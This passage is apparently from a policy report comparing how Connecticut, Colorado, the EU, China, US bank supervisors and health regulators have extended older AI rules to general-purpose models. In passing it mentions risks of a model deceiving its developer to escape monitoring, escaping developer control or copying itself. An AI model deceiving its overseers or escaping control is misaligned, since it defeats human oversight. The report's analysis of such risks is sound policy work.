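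The switch from "automated systems" to "artificial intelligence" mattered for general-purpose models because Connecticut's definition covers any system that learns from data, whether or not it helps make decisions. An assistant like California's Poppy, which is missing from California's inventory, would belong in Connecticut's. Connecticut's inventory records whether a system is linked to a decision, but the system must be listed either way. The assessment is much narrower, since it addresses only discrimination. An agency could complete it for a chat assistant without considering whether its answers contain made-up facts.

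Connecticut has had some practice with these rules. The state's web page *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes an AI Board that evaluates proposed uses, a form that agencies submit for any new or unclear use, and a fuller assessment for higher-risk projects. It also describes the inventory as a list of tools and use cases, which suits general-purpose models better than a list of products would. The page does not show how well the reviews work.

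### Two failed attempts to bind companies

Connecticut's legislature next tried to place similar duties on private companies. SB 2, a 2024 bill that failed, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management policy and impact assessments (Future of Privacy Forum, *Setting the Stage*). A company that complied would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

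A second SB 2 followed in 2025 with a section on general-purpose models. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the developer of any such model that a high-risk system could use would have had to give deployers the documentation they needed to complete an impact assessment, understand the model's outputs and monitor its performance. This was a direct attempt to make the older tool of impact assessment work along a longer chain of companies. The deployer would still have assessed one use, but with information that only the developer could supply.

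Before passing the bill, the Senate removed that section, the duty of reasonable care, and deployers' duties to manage risk and assess impact. For high-risk systems, the bill still required notice before a decision, reasons for an adverse one, and a chance to correct data and appeal, according to the Office of Legislative Research's second analysis, from May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that even this version failed after Lamont threatened a veto over its possible effect on innovation.

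Impact assessments were the main duty Connecticut had placed on itself, but two attempts to extend them to companies failed. Nobody tested whether the state's experience with these assessments would have helped it regulate companies.

### What SB 5 kept and what it borrowed

Connecticut finally passed a law covering private companies in 2026. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* dates the governor's signature to May 29, but the Connecticut General Assembly's own bill history records it on May 27. The law, SB 5, is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). It runs to 39 sections on subjects from social media to school curricula, and three parts of it bear on transfer:

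| | State agencies | Employers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Artificial intelligence", in the words of 2023 for the inventory | Technology that turns personal data into an output used in employment decisions | Developers of broadly trained "foundation models" |
| Trigger | An agency uses or buys an AI system | The output meaningfully alters a decision such as hiring or dismissal | More than 10^26 computing operations in training |
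| Inventory | Kept, with three more facts per system | None | None |
| Impact assessment | Kept, and agencies must now publish it | None | None |
| Main new duty | Follow state standards when using AI for benefits or other decisions that matter | Notify the person before the decision | Do not punish employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Who oversees it | Administrative Services and the Office of Policy and Management | Attorney General | Attorney General |

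The 2023 duties remain only in the first column. Agencies must now also report the date of a system's last impact assessment, whether it has access to personal information, and its known risks. When an agency buys an AI system, it must put the assessment on its website at least 60 days before using the system. The inventory now needs to contain these facts only "to the extent practicable based on available data", and the department must set definitions and reporting formats. These last two changes look like responses to three years of patchy answers from agencies, though the text includes no reasons for them. If so, they are the best sign in the Connecticut record that the state learned from experience, in this case about how to run an inventory of its own tools.

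The new inventory fields and the rules for agencies were also late additions, made by Senate amendment in April 2026, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The rule on benefits and on decisions affecting people's "rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare" closely resembles the LOADinG Act's, which New York had repealed for the second time that February.

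The law puts much lighter duties on employers than on agencies. From October 2027, an employer that uses automated technology as a substantial factor in an employment decision must first tell the applicant or employee the technology's purpose and trade name, and which personal data it will process and how. The law doesn't require employers to conduct a bias audit or risk assessment. But using such technology is no defense against a discrimination complaint, and a court or the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, so employers have a reason to run the kind of audit that New York City requires.

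A language model that sorts applicants would fall under the definition, which covers "any output". But its developer has to give the employer information only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the technology for employment decisions. An employer that screens résumés with an ordinary chat assistant must still explain to applicants how the tool will assess their data, even though the employer may have no way to find out.

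The protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers does not derive from the 2023 law. That law dealt with discrimination arising from agencies' use of AI, while the whistleblower protection applies to private companies based on training compute and deals with risks of death. Developers may not punish employees who have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also set up an anonymous internal channel by January 2027. Covered employees include those who manage the risk that a model will deceive its own developer to escape monitoring, a risk that an inventory of state software would not have revealed. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

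Connecticut clearly took this language from California's 2025 act, which has the same compute threshold and the same figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and a billion dollars in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Connecticut left out the published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting that go with the language in California. Connecticut's section also defines catastrophic risk by what a "frontier model" might do, but never defines a frontier model. It leaves out California's provision on models that escape their developer's control, so an escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to something else on the list, such as a cyberattack.

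A pilot program starting in July 2027 is closer to the older practice of auditing. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent organizations to verify AI models. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of each is acceptable, and how to measure them. An organization must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. Studies of hiring audits suggest a similar rule. A company can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not against the state.

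The offices that gained experience from the 2023 law will not run any of this. Administrative Services keeps the inventory, while the Attorney General enforces the hiring and whistleblower rules and Consumer Protection runs the pilot. SB 5 also directs the Attorney General to appoint a technology fellow, with a nonprofit's assistance, to help the office acquire technical knowledge of AI. Legislators evidently thought the office needed more of this knowledge, and they chose an outside source over the state's own reviewers.

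### Colorado: three laws and a moving exception for chatbots

Colorado began with one industry, insurance. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. The state's insurance commissioner writes separate detailed rules for each kind of insurance. The first rules, for life insurers, took effect in November 2023 and required a governance and risk management framework. The commissioner extended these rules to car and health insurers in 2025.

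The 2021 law does not mention chatbots, which were not yet a concern. It defines an algorithm as a computational process that informs human decisions in insurance, so it would probably cover a language model that helps an underwriter, but would not cover the same model answering trivia questions. The law could apply to a new technology without an amendment because it covered decisions in one industry.

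In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, which covers "high-risk" AI systems that make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists the areas covered as education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also needed a risk management program and impact assessments. It roughly extended the insurance approach to the whole economy, and it counted insurers already bound by the 2021 rules as compliant.

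Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

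Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), drops the "high-risk" label and instead regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It keeps most of the areas covered in 2024 but leaves out legal services. Companies no longer have to take reasonable care or assess impact. A deployer must give notice and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the technology's role. The person affected can have wrong data corrected and get a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also makes special allowances for insurers, creditors and health organizations, which have their own regulators (Holland & Knight, 2026).

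Some new provisions suit general-purpose models better than the old law did. A developer must tell deployers about updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings, that are likely to affect the output in a relevant way. The record-keeping rules mention version identifiers, which would help an investigator establish which model rejected someone.

The rules for general chatbots changed more than almost any others. The 2024 law exempted technology that converses with consumers in natural language to inform them or answer their questions, provided it was subject to a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. A chatbot lost that exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Under the 2026 law, a chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. The test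 now depends on what people intend and write down rather than on what the tool does in practice. ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the law.

Suppose a landlord pastes rental applications into a chat assistant and rejects whoever it ranks last. Under the 2024 law, the ranking would have been a substantial factor in a housing decision, so the exception for chatbots would not have applied. Under the 2026 law, the landlord probably still has duties, because the landlord intends to use the assistant in the decision. The assistant's developer almost certainly has none, because it neither sold the assistant for that purpose nor permitted the use.

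The 2026 law also exempts tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. Relins and Birks warned against relying on human review of such summaries, but Colorado's lawmakers kept the older assumption that a human reader makes the output safe.

Colorado's lawmakers had no practical experience with the 2024 law to draw on when they wrote the 2026 one, because no company had ever completed an impact assessment to satisfy it and the Attorney General had never enforced it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026) mentions several task forces between the two laws, so there was plenty of deliberation, and lawmakers could also have learned from objections, lobbying and a lawsuit. The state's insurance division does have practical experience, and it keeps its own rules.

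The shared wording of these laws is even weaker evidence that regulatory experience carried over. California's 2023 inventory law excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. Colorado's 2024 law, Connecticut's 2025 bill and the two states' 2026 laws exclude them too, in similar lists. Connecticut and Colorado also exempt developers from disclosure, in nearly the same words, unless they advertised, marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for the decisions these laws cover. Drafters clearly read one another's bills or worked from a common model, which they could have done just as easily if no state had ever supervised a risk score.

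### The European Union: tiers that needed a purpose

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring by public authorities. It set strict requirements for high-risk systems, which were either safety parts of regulated products or tools for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and left other systems largely unregulated. The high-risk rules followed European product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a machine or toy is for, tests it for that use and vouches for it before sale.

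Classification therefore depended on the "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This is easy to identify for a tool like Smart Check. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and regulators would have had two bad ways to classify it. If they went by the developer's stated purpose, which might be just "generating text", the high-risk rules would not apply to the model even when thousands of employers built hiring tools on it. If they went by the riskiest use anyone could find, practically every capable model would be high-risk, including one that its users asked only for recipes.

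Putting the models in the high-risk tier would not have solved the problem either, because the requirements there also depend on a system's intended purpose. A provider has to identify the risks that arise from the intended use and foreseeable misuse, declare a level of accuracy, and design suitable human oversight. No provider can do this for an unlimited list of uses. The Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within eight fixed areas, none of which would have covered a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

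The EU's member states, negotiating in the Council, spent two years trying to fix the old structure. A draft from November 2021 placed the burden on whoever gave a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed to apply the high-risk requirements, suitably adapted, to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. A provider would be exempt if it excluded every high-risk use in its instructions and did so in good faith. The EU later dropped this exemption, which resembles the usage-policy test that Colorado adopted in 2026.

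The European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. In December, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter, which became part of the AI Act in 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose model by how it was made and what it can do, however the developer sells it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition's references to "self-supervision at scale" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks".

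All developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

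Some older parts did carry over. The Act takes technical documentation and the idea of placing a product on the market from product law, and it still uses intended purpose to decide when a system built on a general-purpose model is high-risk. The compute threshold, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and the enforcement arrangement were new. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities mostly oversee high-risk systems, so an inspector in Spain who becomes expert in hiring tools will not be the person who questions a frontier developer.

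The two parts also apply from different dates. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The postponed duties for listed high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. The EU therefore had not yet applied the high-risk tier to any tool when it concluded that its tiers could not cover general-purpose models. It based that conclusion on legal reasoning, which is quite persuasive, rather than on regulatory experience.

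### China: one filing system, three sets of rules

China is the best case for transfer, because the same regulator applied the same regulatory machinery to a new technology within about eighteen months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, led the drafting of rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what a person sees in a news feed or an online shop's search results. The rules took effect in March 2022 and also covered algorithms that generate content, a category that became more important a year later.

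A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch. It enters the algorithm's type and use in the CAC's online system, attaches its own safety assessment of the algorithm, and supplies a description for publication. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it and issue a number, which the company must display. Such a service also needs a security assessment under separate state rules, the main ones from 2018. The CAC published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022.

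The next two sets of rules refer back to this procedure by name:

| Rules | In force | What they cover | What they reused | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Algorithms that select, rank or generate information for users | Security assessments from 2018 | The filing system |
| "Deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video | Filing and security assessment | Labels on synthetic content; filing by suppliers of the technology |
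| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public in mainland China | Filing and security assessment | Duties on training data and on the people who label it |

The trigger and the regulator stayed the same throughout, and reusing them saved time. The CAC published a first list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms in June 2023. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, about two weeks after the generative AI rules took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed registration. An agency that first had to build a website, write forms and explain algorithm filings to companies could hardly have moved as fast.

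China's speed has other possible explanations. Its leadership gave the matter priority, the CAC had long experience of making internet companies obey, and a company that displeases the CAC can lose its business. The older filing was also not enough by itself. In practice, officials added a second, much more demanding review for generative services, which requires providers to submit test results before opening to the public.

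Regulators kept almost all of the filing procedure but had to write new technical requirements for that review, because the 2022 self-assessment had no test for an open-ended chatbot. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks. It requires a provider to check at least 4,000 sampled items of training data by hand, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and have at least 90 percent of 1,000 sampled answers judged acceptable.

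The drafting also shows that an old rule did not fit generative AI. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generated content to be true and accurate and making providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. No developer of a language model can guarantee either. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator probably made the change because of companies' comments, but at least it did so before the rule came into force.

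China's reuse of its earlier rules works poorly for frontier risks. The rules apply to services that can influence public opinion, which is a sensible criterion for a news feed but an odd one for a model that can break into a hospital's network. The generative AI rules don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally, because it isn't offered to the public. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The 2024 document also urged developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no tests for these risks.

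The 90 percent standard is also unsuited to catastrophic risk. A service can fail 100 of 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave useful help with a nerve agent in one request out of ten would be a disaster. China addresses dangerous capabilities more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, revised in 2025, but the framework is voluntary guidance from the same standards committee.

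The evidence from China supports partial transfer more strongly than that from Connecticut, Colorado or the EU, and the part that transferred was control over content. There is also a risk of a competency trap, because a regulator with a working system for deciding which answers a chatbot may give has good reason to keep refining it, even when a model the public can't use poses the more serious danger. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the reviews because the published entries are short and most test results are secret.

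### Twenty jurisdictions and their old institutions

Four cases could be unusual, so Schwab and colleagues' comparison of twenty jurisdictions is useful. Their August 2026 draft covers the EU and nineteen others that host no frontier developer, but not the United States or China. They read the laws, guidance and strategies that existed by July 30, 2026, and recorded every provision, or the lack of any, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

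Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its own findings.

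Governments have mostly given responsibility for general-purpose AI to existing offices, and four in five of the bodies involved had mandates that predate it. Schwab and colleagues find that the resulting duties fall on those the older rules already covered, namely deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, and rarely on whoever trained the model. Incident reports go through channels borrowed from other fields. Prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

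Their own example shows the drawback of this approach. A developer largely settles whether a model can produce sexual images of children when it chooses the training data and safety tuning, but a law aimed at conduct takes effect only once somebody has made such an image. The older agency may therefore enforce the law well and still act too late to prevent the harm.

The lack of a frontier developer could explain much of this pattern, even if older institutions had no influence. A government can't easily inspect a company that has no staff or computers on its territory, so it regulates the businesses it can reach. Schwab and colleagues offer a partial answer by citing a comparison of the EU's law with that of California, which hosts several frontier developers. California's act also omits near misses from its reporting duties and has no mechanism for combining related small incidents, so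 distance from developers doesn't explain all the gaps.

The percentages count provisions, so a country that publishes a lot of non-binding guidance lowers the overall binding share, and a single strong statute has little effect on it. More important, the mapping records who holds a mandate and what the text requires, not what the office has done. An old office with a new mandate might have spent ten years testing risk scores, or it might never have opened a case. New York City's algorithm office would have appeared in such a dataset during the 25 months when it wrote no policies on fair use.

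## Scope decisions by bank and health regulators

Schwab and colleagues recorded which existing offices received new mandates, but not what those offices knew. More is documented about American bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued instructions for examining credit scoring models in 1997. It had nearly thirty years of practice by April 2026, when it and two other agencies left language models out of their guidance on models. Health regulators with long experience of predictive tools made different choices about the same technology.

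### What bank examiners looked for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many of their investments could lose value at once. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the later rules to that failure, in which too few independent people questioned the models. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

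The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The Federal Reserve's cover letter warned of losses from decisions based on models that are incorrect or misused. To prevent them, the agencies expected banks to practise model risk management, which has five main parts:

- Inventory: the bank lists its models, with enough information to judge the risk of each.
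- Conceptual soundness: a reviewer examines the design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests the builders ran.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's output with what later happened.
- Independent challenge: people who did not build the model criticise it, and have the expertise and standing to get it changed.
- Monitoring: the bank keeps checking whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

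### A loan-default model goes through the steps

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The short inventory entry lists the model's owner, its purpose, and the loans it affects. To check conceptual soundness, a reviewer asks why the model uses income, existing debt and payment history, and whether the estimated risk rises with debt as it should. The reviewer can also build a simpler model from the same data and see where their estimates differ.

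A year later, the bank knows who defaulted. With invented figures for 10,000 loans, the outcomes analysis might look like this:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 57 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 126 |
| High | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 171 |

The model did well in the low and medium bands and badly in the high one. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the high band's total by about 10 either way (the square root of 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), so 51 extra defaults are about five times the usual variation. Defaults aren't fully independent, because a recession makes many people default together, but a competent reviewer would still ask for changes after seeing a gap this large. The bank could recalibrate the model, lend less to the riskiest applicants, or add a margin to the estimates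 until it had a better model.

Within the first year, the bank can monitor for missed payments and for applicants whose incomes or debts differ from those in the training data. But it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, a gap that hiring tools share.

### The same steps with a customer-service assistant

The bank might license a language model to answer customers' questions in its app about fees, lost cards and disputed payments. It is debatable whether this system meets the 2011 definition of a model, because it gives customers text rather than a quantitative estimate.

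The bank can still list the assistant in its inventory, although one entry covers every question a customer might ask. Checking conceptual soundness is much harder because the bank did not choose the model's design or training data, and no theory predicts how the model will answer a question about overdraft fees. The reviewer can ask a rival assistant the same questions, but this shows which one answers better without explaining why either fails.

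Outcomes analysis is harder still, because no later event shows whether an answer was good. The bank can have staff grade a sample of conversations. If they find 20 wrong answers in 1,000, the error rate is about 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.1 percent. That rate is useful, but it gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong deadline for reporting a fraudulent transfer, which may lose a customer the money.

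A sample can also easily miss rare but serious errors, and finding none puts only a rough upper limit on how often they occur. In the loan example, the bank eventually sees every default among the loans it made, whereas here it sees only the mistakes that graders or customers catch.

Independent reviewers can still challenge the assistant. They cannot rebuild it from its data, but they can try to make it promise a refund or reveal another customer's balance. The bank can still monitor the assistant too, but it now has to track changes in both its customers and the model, which the vendor may update without the bank's involvement.

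Meghji, formerly the FDIC's chief innovation officer, advises banks to fit their high-risk AI into existing model risk programs and to document where those programs fit poorly, such as with outputs that vary from one run to the next, models the bank did not train, and continuous vendor updates. The customer-service assistant creates largely the same problems. He also expects banks to rate a chatbot as lower risk than an underwriting model. That is reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions, but not for one that can issue refunds or move money.

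American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, overstates the contrast between credit models and generative AI. It argues that a bank can validate a credit model before use because the model's behavior "can be fully understood in advance". The losses of 2008 suggest otherwise, and the agencies accept that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. The real advantage of a credit model is that the bank can eventually count its mistakes.

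### April 2026: "novel and rapidly evolving"

On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which keeps all five parts in some form and covers vendors' products. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Other AI, such as a machine learning model that flags fraudulent payments, stays in scope.

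The boundary depends on the type of technology rather than the decision it informs. A conventional statistical model that predicts loan defaults is in scope, but a generative model that a bank prompts to predict the same defaults is not, even though the borrower faces the same refusal and outcomes analysis works equally well on both. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had earlier recommended that regulators consider the reliability, efficiency and risks of each specific use rather than the technology in general, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman*.

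The exclusion changes less for banks than it may seem, because the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, even over a credit model, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

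In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. They had made a similar request in March 2021, when five agencies asked banks how they used AI and what controls they thought appropriate, as regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021) reported.

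Supervisors addressed AI in the meantime. In a May speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said that AI tools were evolving much earlier than many had expected. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

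### November 2026: the OCC borrows from its old method

On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for examining the kinds of AI it had left out in April. OCC (2026) calls them "super intelligence" only because a recent executive order gave that name to what federal law had called artificial intelligence, and the term includes ordinary chatbots.

One of the framework's sixteen components is headed "Model Risk Management Extensions". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, some of the older principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to the rate of change, to varying outputs, and to models that vendors continually update. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For the customer-service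 assistant, that would mean searching for dangerous answers as well as grading a random sample.

The framework also starts from a defined purpose. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system is and is not for, which data it may use and what actions it may take. The inventory may link these limits to a named owner. When the system changes materially, the bank may reassess it.

Risk ratings depend on the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system do alone, and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. These criteria divide systems better than the April footnote, which would have put the sophisticated drafting tool out of scope without accounting for the consequences of the agent failing.

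The OCC took less than seven months to address technology it had called too novel for its guidance. The framework suggests considerations that examiners may use but creates no duties for banks, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. It is too recent for there to be evidence that examiners have used it to identify a faulty assistant.

### The FDA asks what the product is for

The FDA reviews medical devices as well as drugs, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges this intended use from labels, advertising, other statements and the circumstances of sale. Intended use also affects how the FDA reviews a new device. Most devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which requires the same intended use.

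Reviewing a tool for a stated use suits narrow tools well. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans states which patients and scans the software is for, and tests it against expert readings. By late 2024, the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 devices that used AI, none of them based on a large language model.

A general chatbot largely falls outside this system, even without a special exclusion. It is not a device if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about chest pain. When OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Colorado's exemption for general chatbots also depends on intent, as well as on a written usage policy. The FDA has more room than Colorado to question a disclaimer because it can consider the circumstances, but doing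 so for a product with millions of uses would be a large undertaking.

Congress also exempted some software from the device rules in 2016, including tools that support a clinician's decision, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model's stated reasons may leave out what drove its answer, so reading them is a weak form of review. The FDA loosened its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against certain software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

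### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's most useful contribution may be its method for handling updates. A maker must normally return to the FDA before making a significant change to a device, which could mean a new application every time software is retrained on new data. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

Such a plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the protocol for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose a hospital tool flags possible fractures on X-rays. The maker might plan to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals, test each version on the same 2,000 images, and release a version only if it still catches at least 95 percent of fractures. As long as the maker follows the plan, it can release each new version without a new application. The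 maker needs a new review if it wants the tool to detect tumors as well.

New York City's annual hiring audits have no rule that specifies in advance which changes need testing and what result each change must achieve.

A change plan carries over only partly to generative devices. A company that builds a medical product on another company's language model cannot say in advance how the developer will change the model, although it can insist on a fixed version and test a replacement before switching. Testing also takes more work when the output is prose, because clinicians have to read 2,000 discharge summaries to judge whether the new version leaves out something important, while a computer can score 2,000 fracture flags in seconds.

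In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting to devices that use generative AI. Its members discussed invented content, the difficulty of evaluating open-ended output, and companies that know little about the models in their own products. They saw a need for clear information about a device's intended use and its model's limits, and for monitoring after sale, because testing beforehand would not reveal every failure.

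At the committee's second meeting, in November 2025, the FDA applied its older method to generative AI for mental health. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, then varied the case, for instance by making the chatbot available without a prescription or to children. Each variation changed the intended use, the users or the degree of supervision, so the panel could discuss specific questions about risk, such as how the chatbot should respond to a patient who mentions suicide. This procedure works for a therapy product, but it doesn't show how to regulate a general assistant that a depressed person turns to.

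### The health-records rule that stretched to generative tools

The federal office that certifies health-record software took nearly the opposite approach to the bank regulators. In a December 2023 rule, it created a category called "predictive decision support" for technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions.

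That wording does not exclude generative AI, and the office explained that large language models could fall within it. A tool that drafts a treatment recommendation from a patient's notes would count, but one that only transcribes a conversation probably would not, since it supports no particular decision.

From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users a set of facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, its inputs, the makeup of its training data, and measures of its accuracy and fairness. These disclosures are often compared to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so. Certification is formally voluntary, but federal payment programs give hospitals strong reasons to use certified systems.

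The label works well for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because a hospital can read which patients were in the training data and how often the tool was right. For a tool built on a general-purpose model, the software company can state the intended use and test the tool for it, but may know very little about the data used to train the underlying model. The health rule shares this weakness with New Mexico's disclosure bill, but in a milder form because it at least applies to tools with a specific use.

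In December 2025, the office proposed removing the label requirements as part of a much wider reduction of its certification rules. Developers would no longer have to provide the information on the label for either sepsis predictors or generative tools. The office could have exempted only language models if the problem had been that the label did not suit them.

### Limits of method, or fewer rules

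The bank exclusion could be evidence that experience does not transfer, since agencies that had examined credit models since the 1990s could not extend their main method to a general-purpose model. But declining to extend it can also be a benefit of experience. An inexperienced regulator might have required every bank to validate its chatbot like a credit model, and banks would have produced reports with little connection to whether the answers were safe.

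The agencies' April explanation does not settle which reading is right, because it calls the technology "novel and rapidly evolving" without identifying which step in validation fails. The American Banker article calls the exclusion an honest acknowledgment that traditional validation before deployment is nearly impossible for these tools, but the agencies did not give that reason themselves. The November framework is better evidence because it cites varying outputs and vendor updates as reasons to adapt the older principles. By then, at least one agency could identify where its method was weak and keep the parts that still worked.

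The OCC may not have needed its experience to write the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not supervise banks, had published voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI in July 2024 that covered many of the same concerns. The OCC's advantage is that its examiners visit banks, can demand documents, and already know how a bank assigns responsibility for a model. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

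Deregulation is a serious alternative explanation for the April decision. When the OCC announced the new guidance, it linked it to efforts to reduce "unnecessary burden" (OCC, 2026). The agencies also loosened their expectations for ordinary models, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions on credit scoring, the technology it had supervised longest. Earlier, the OCC had told small banks that they did not need to validate their models every year and described this as the start of a broader review (*OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*).

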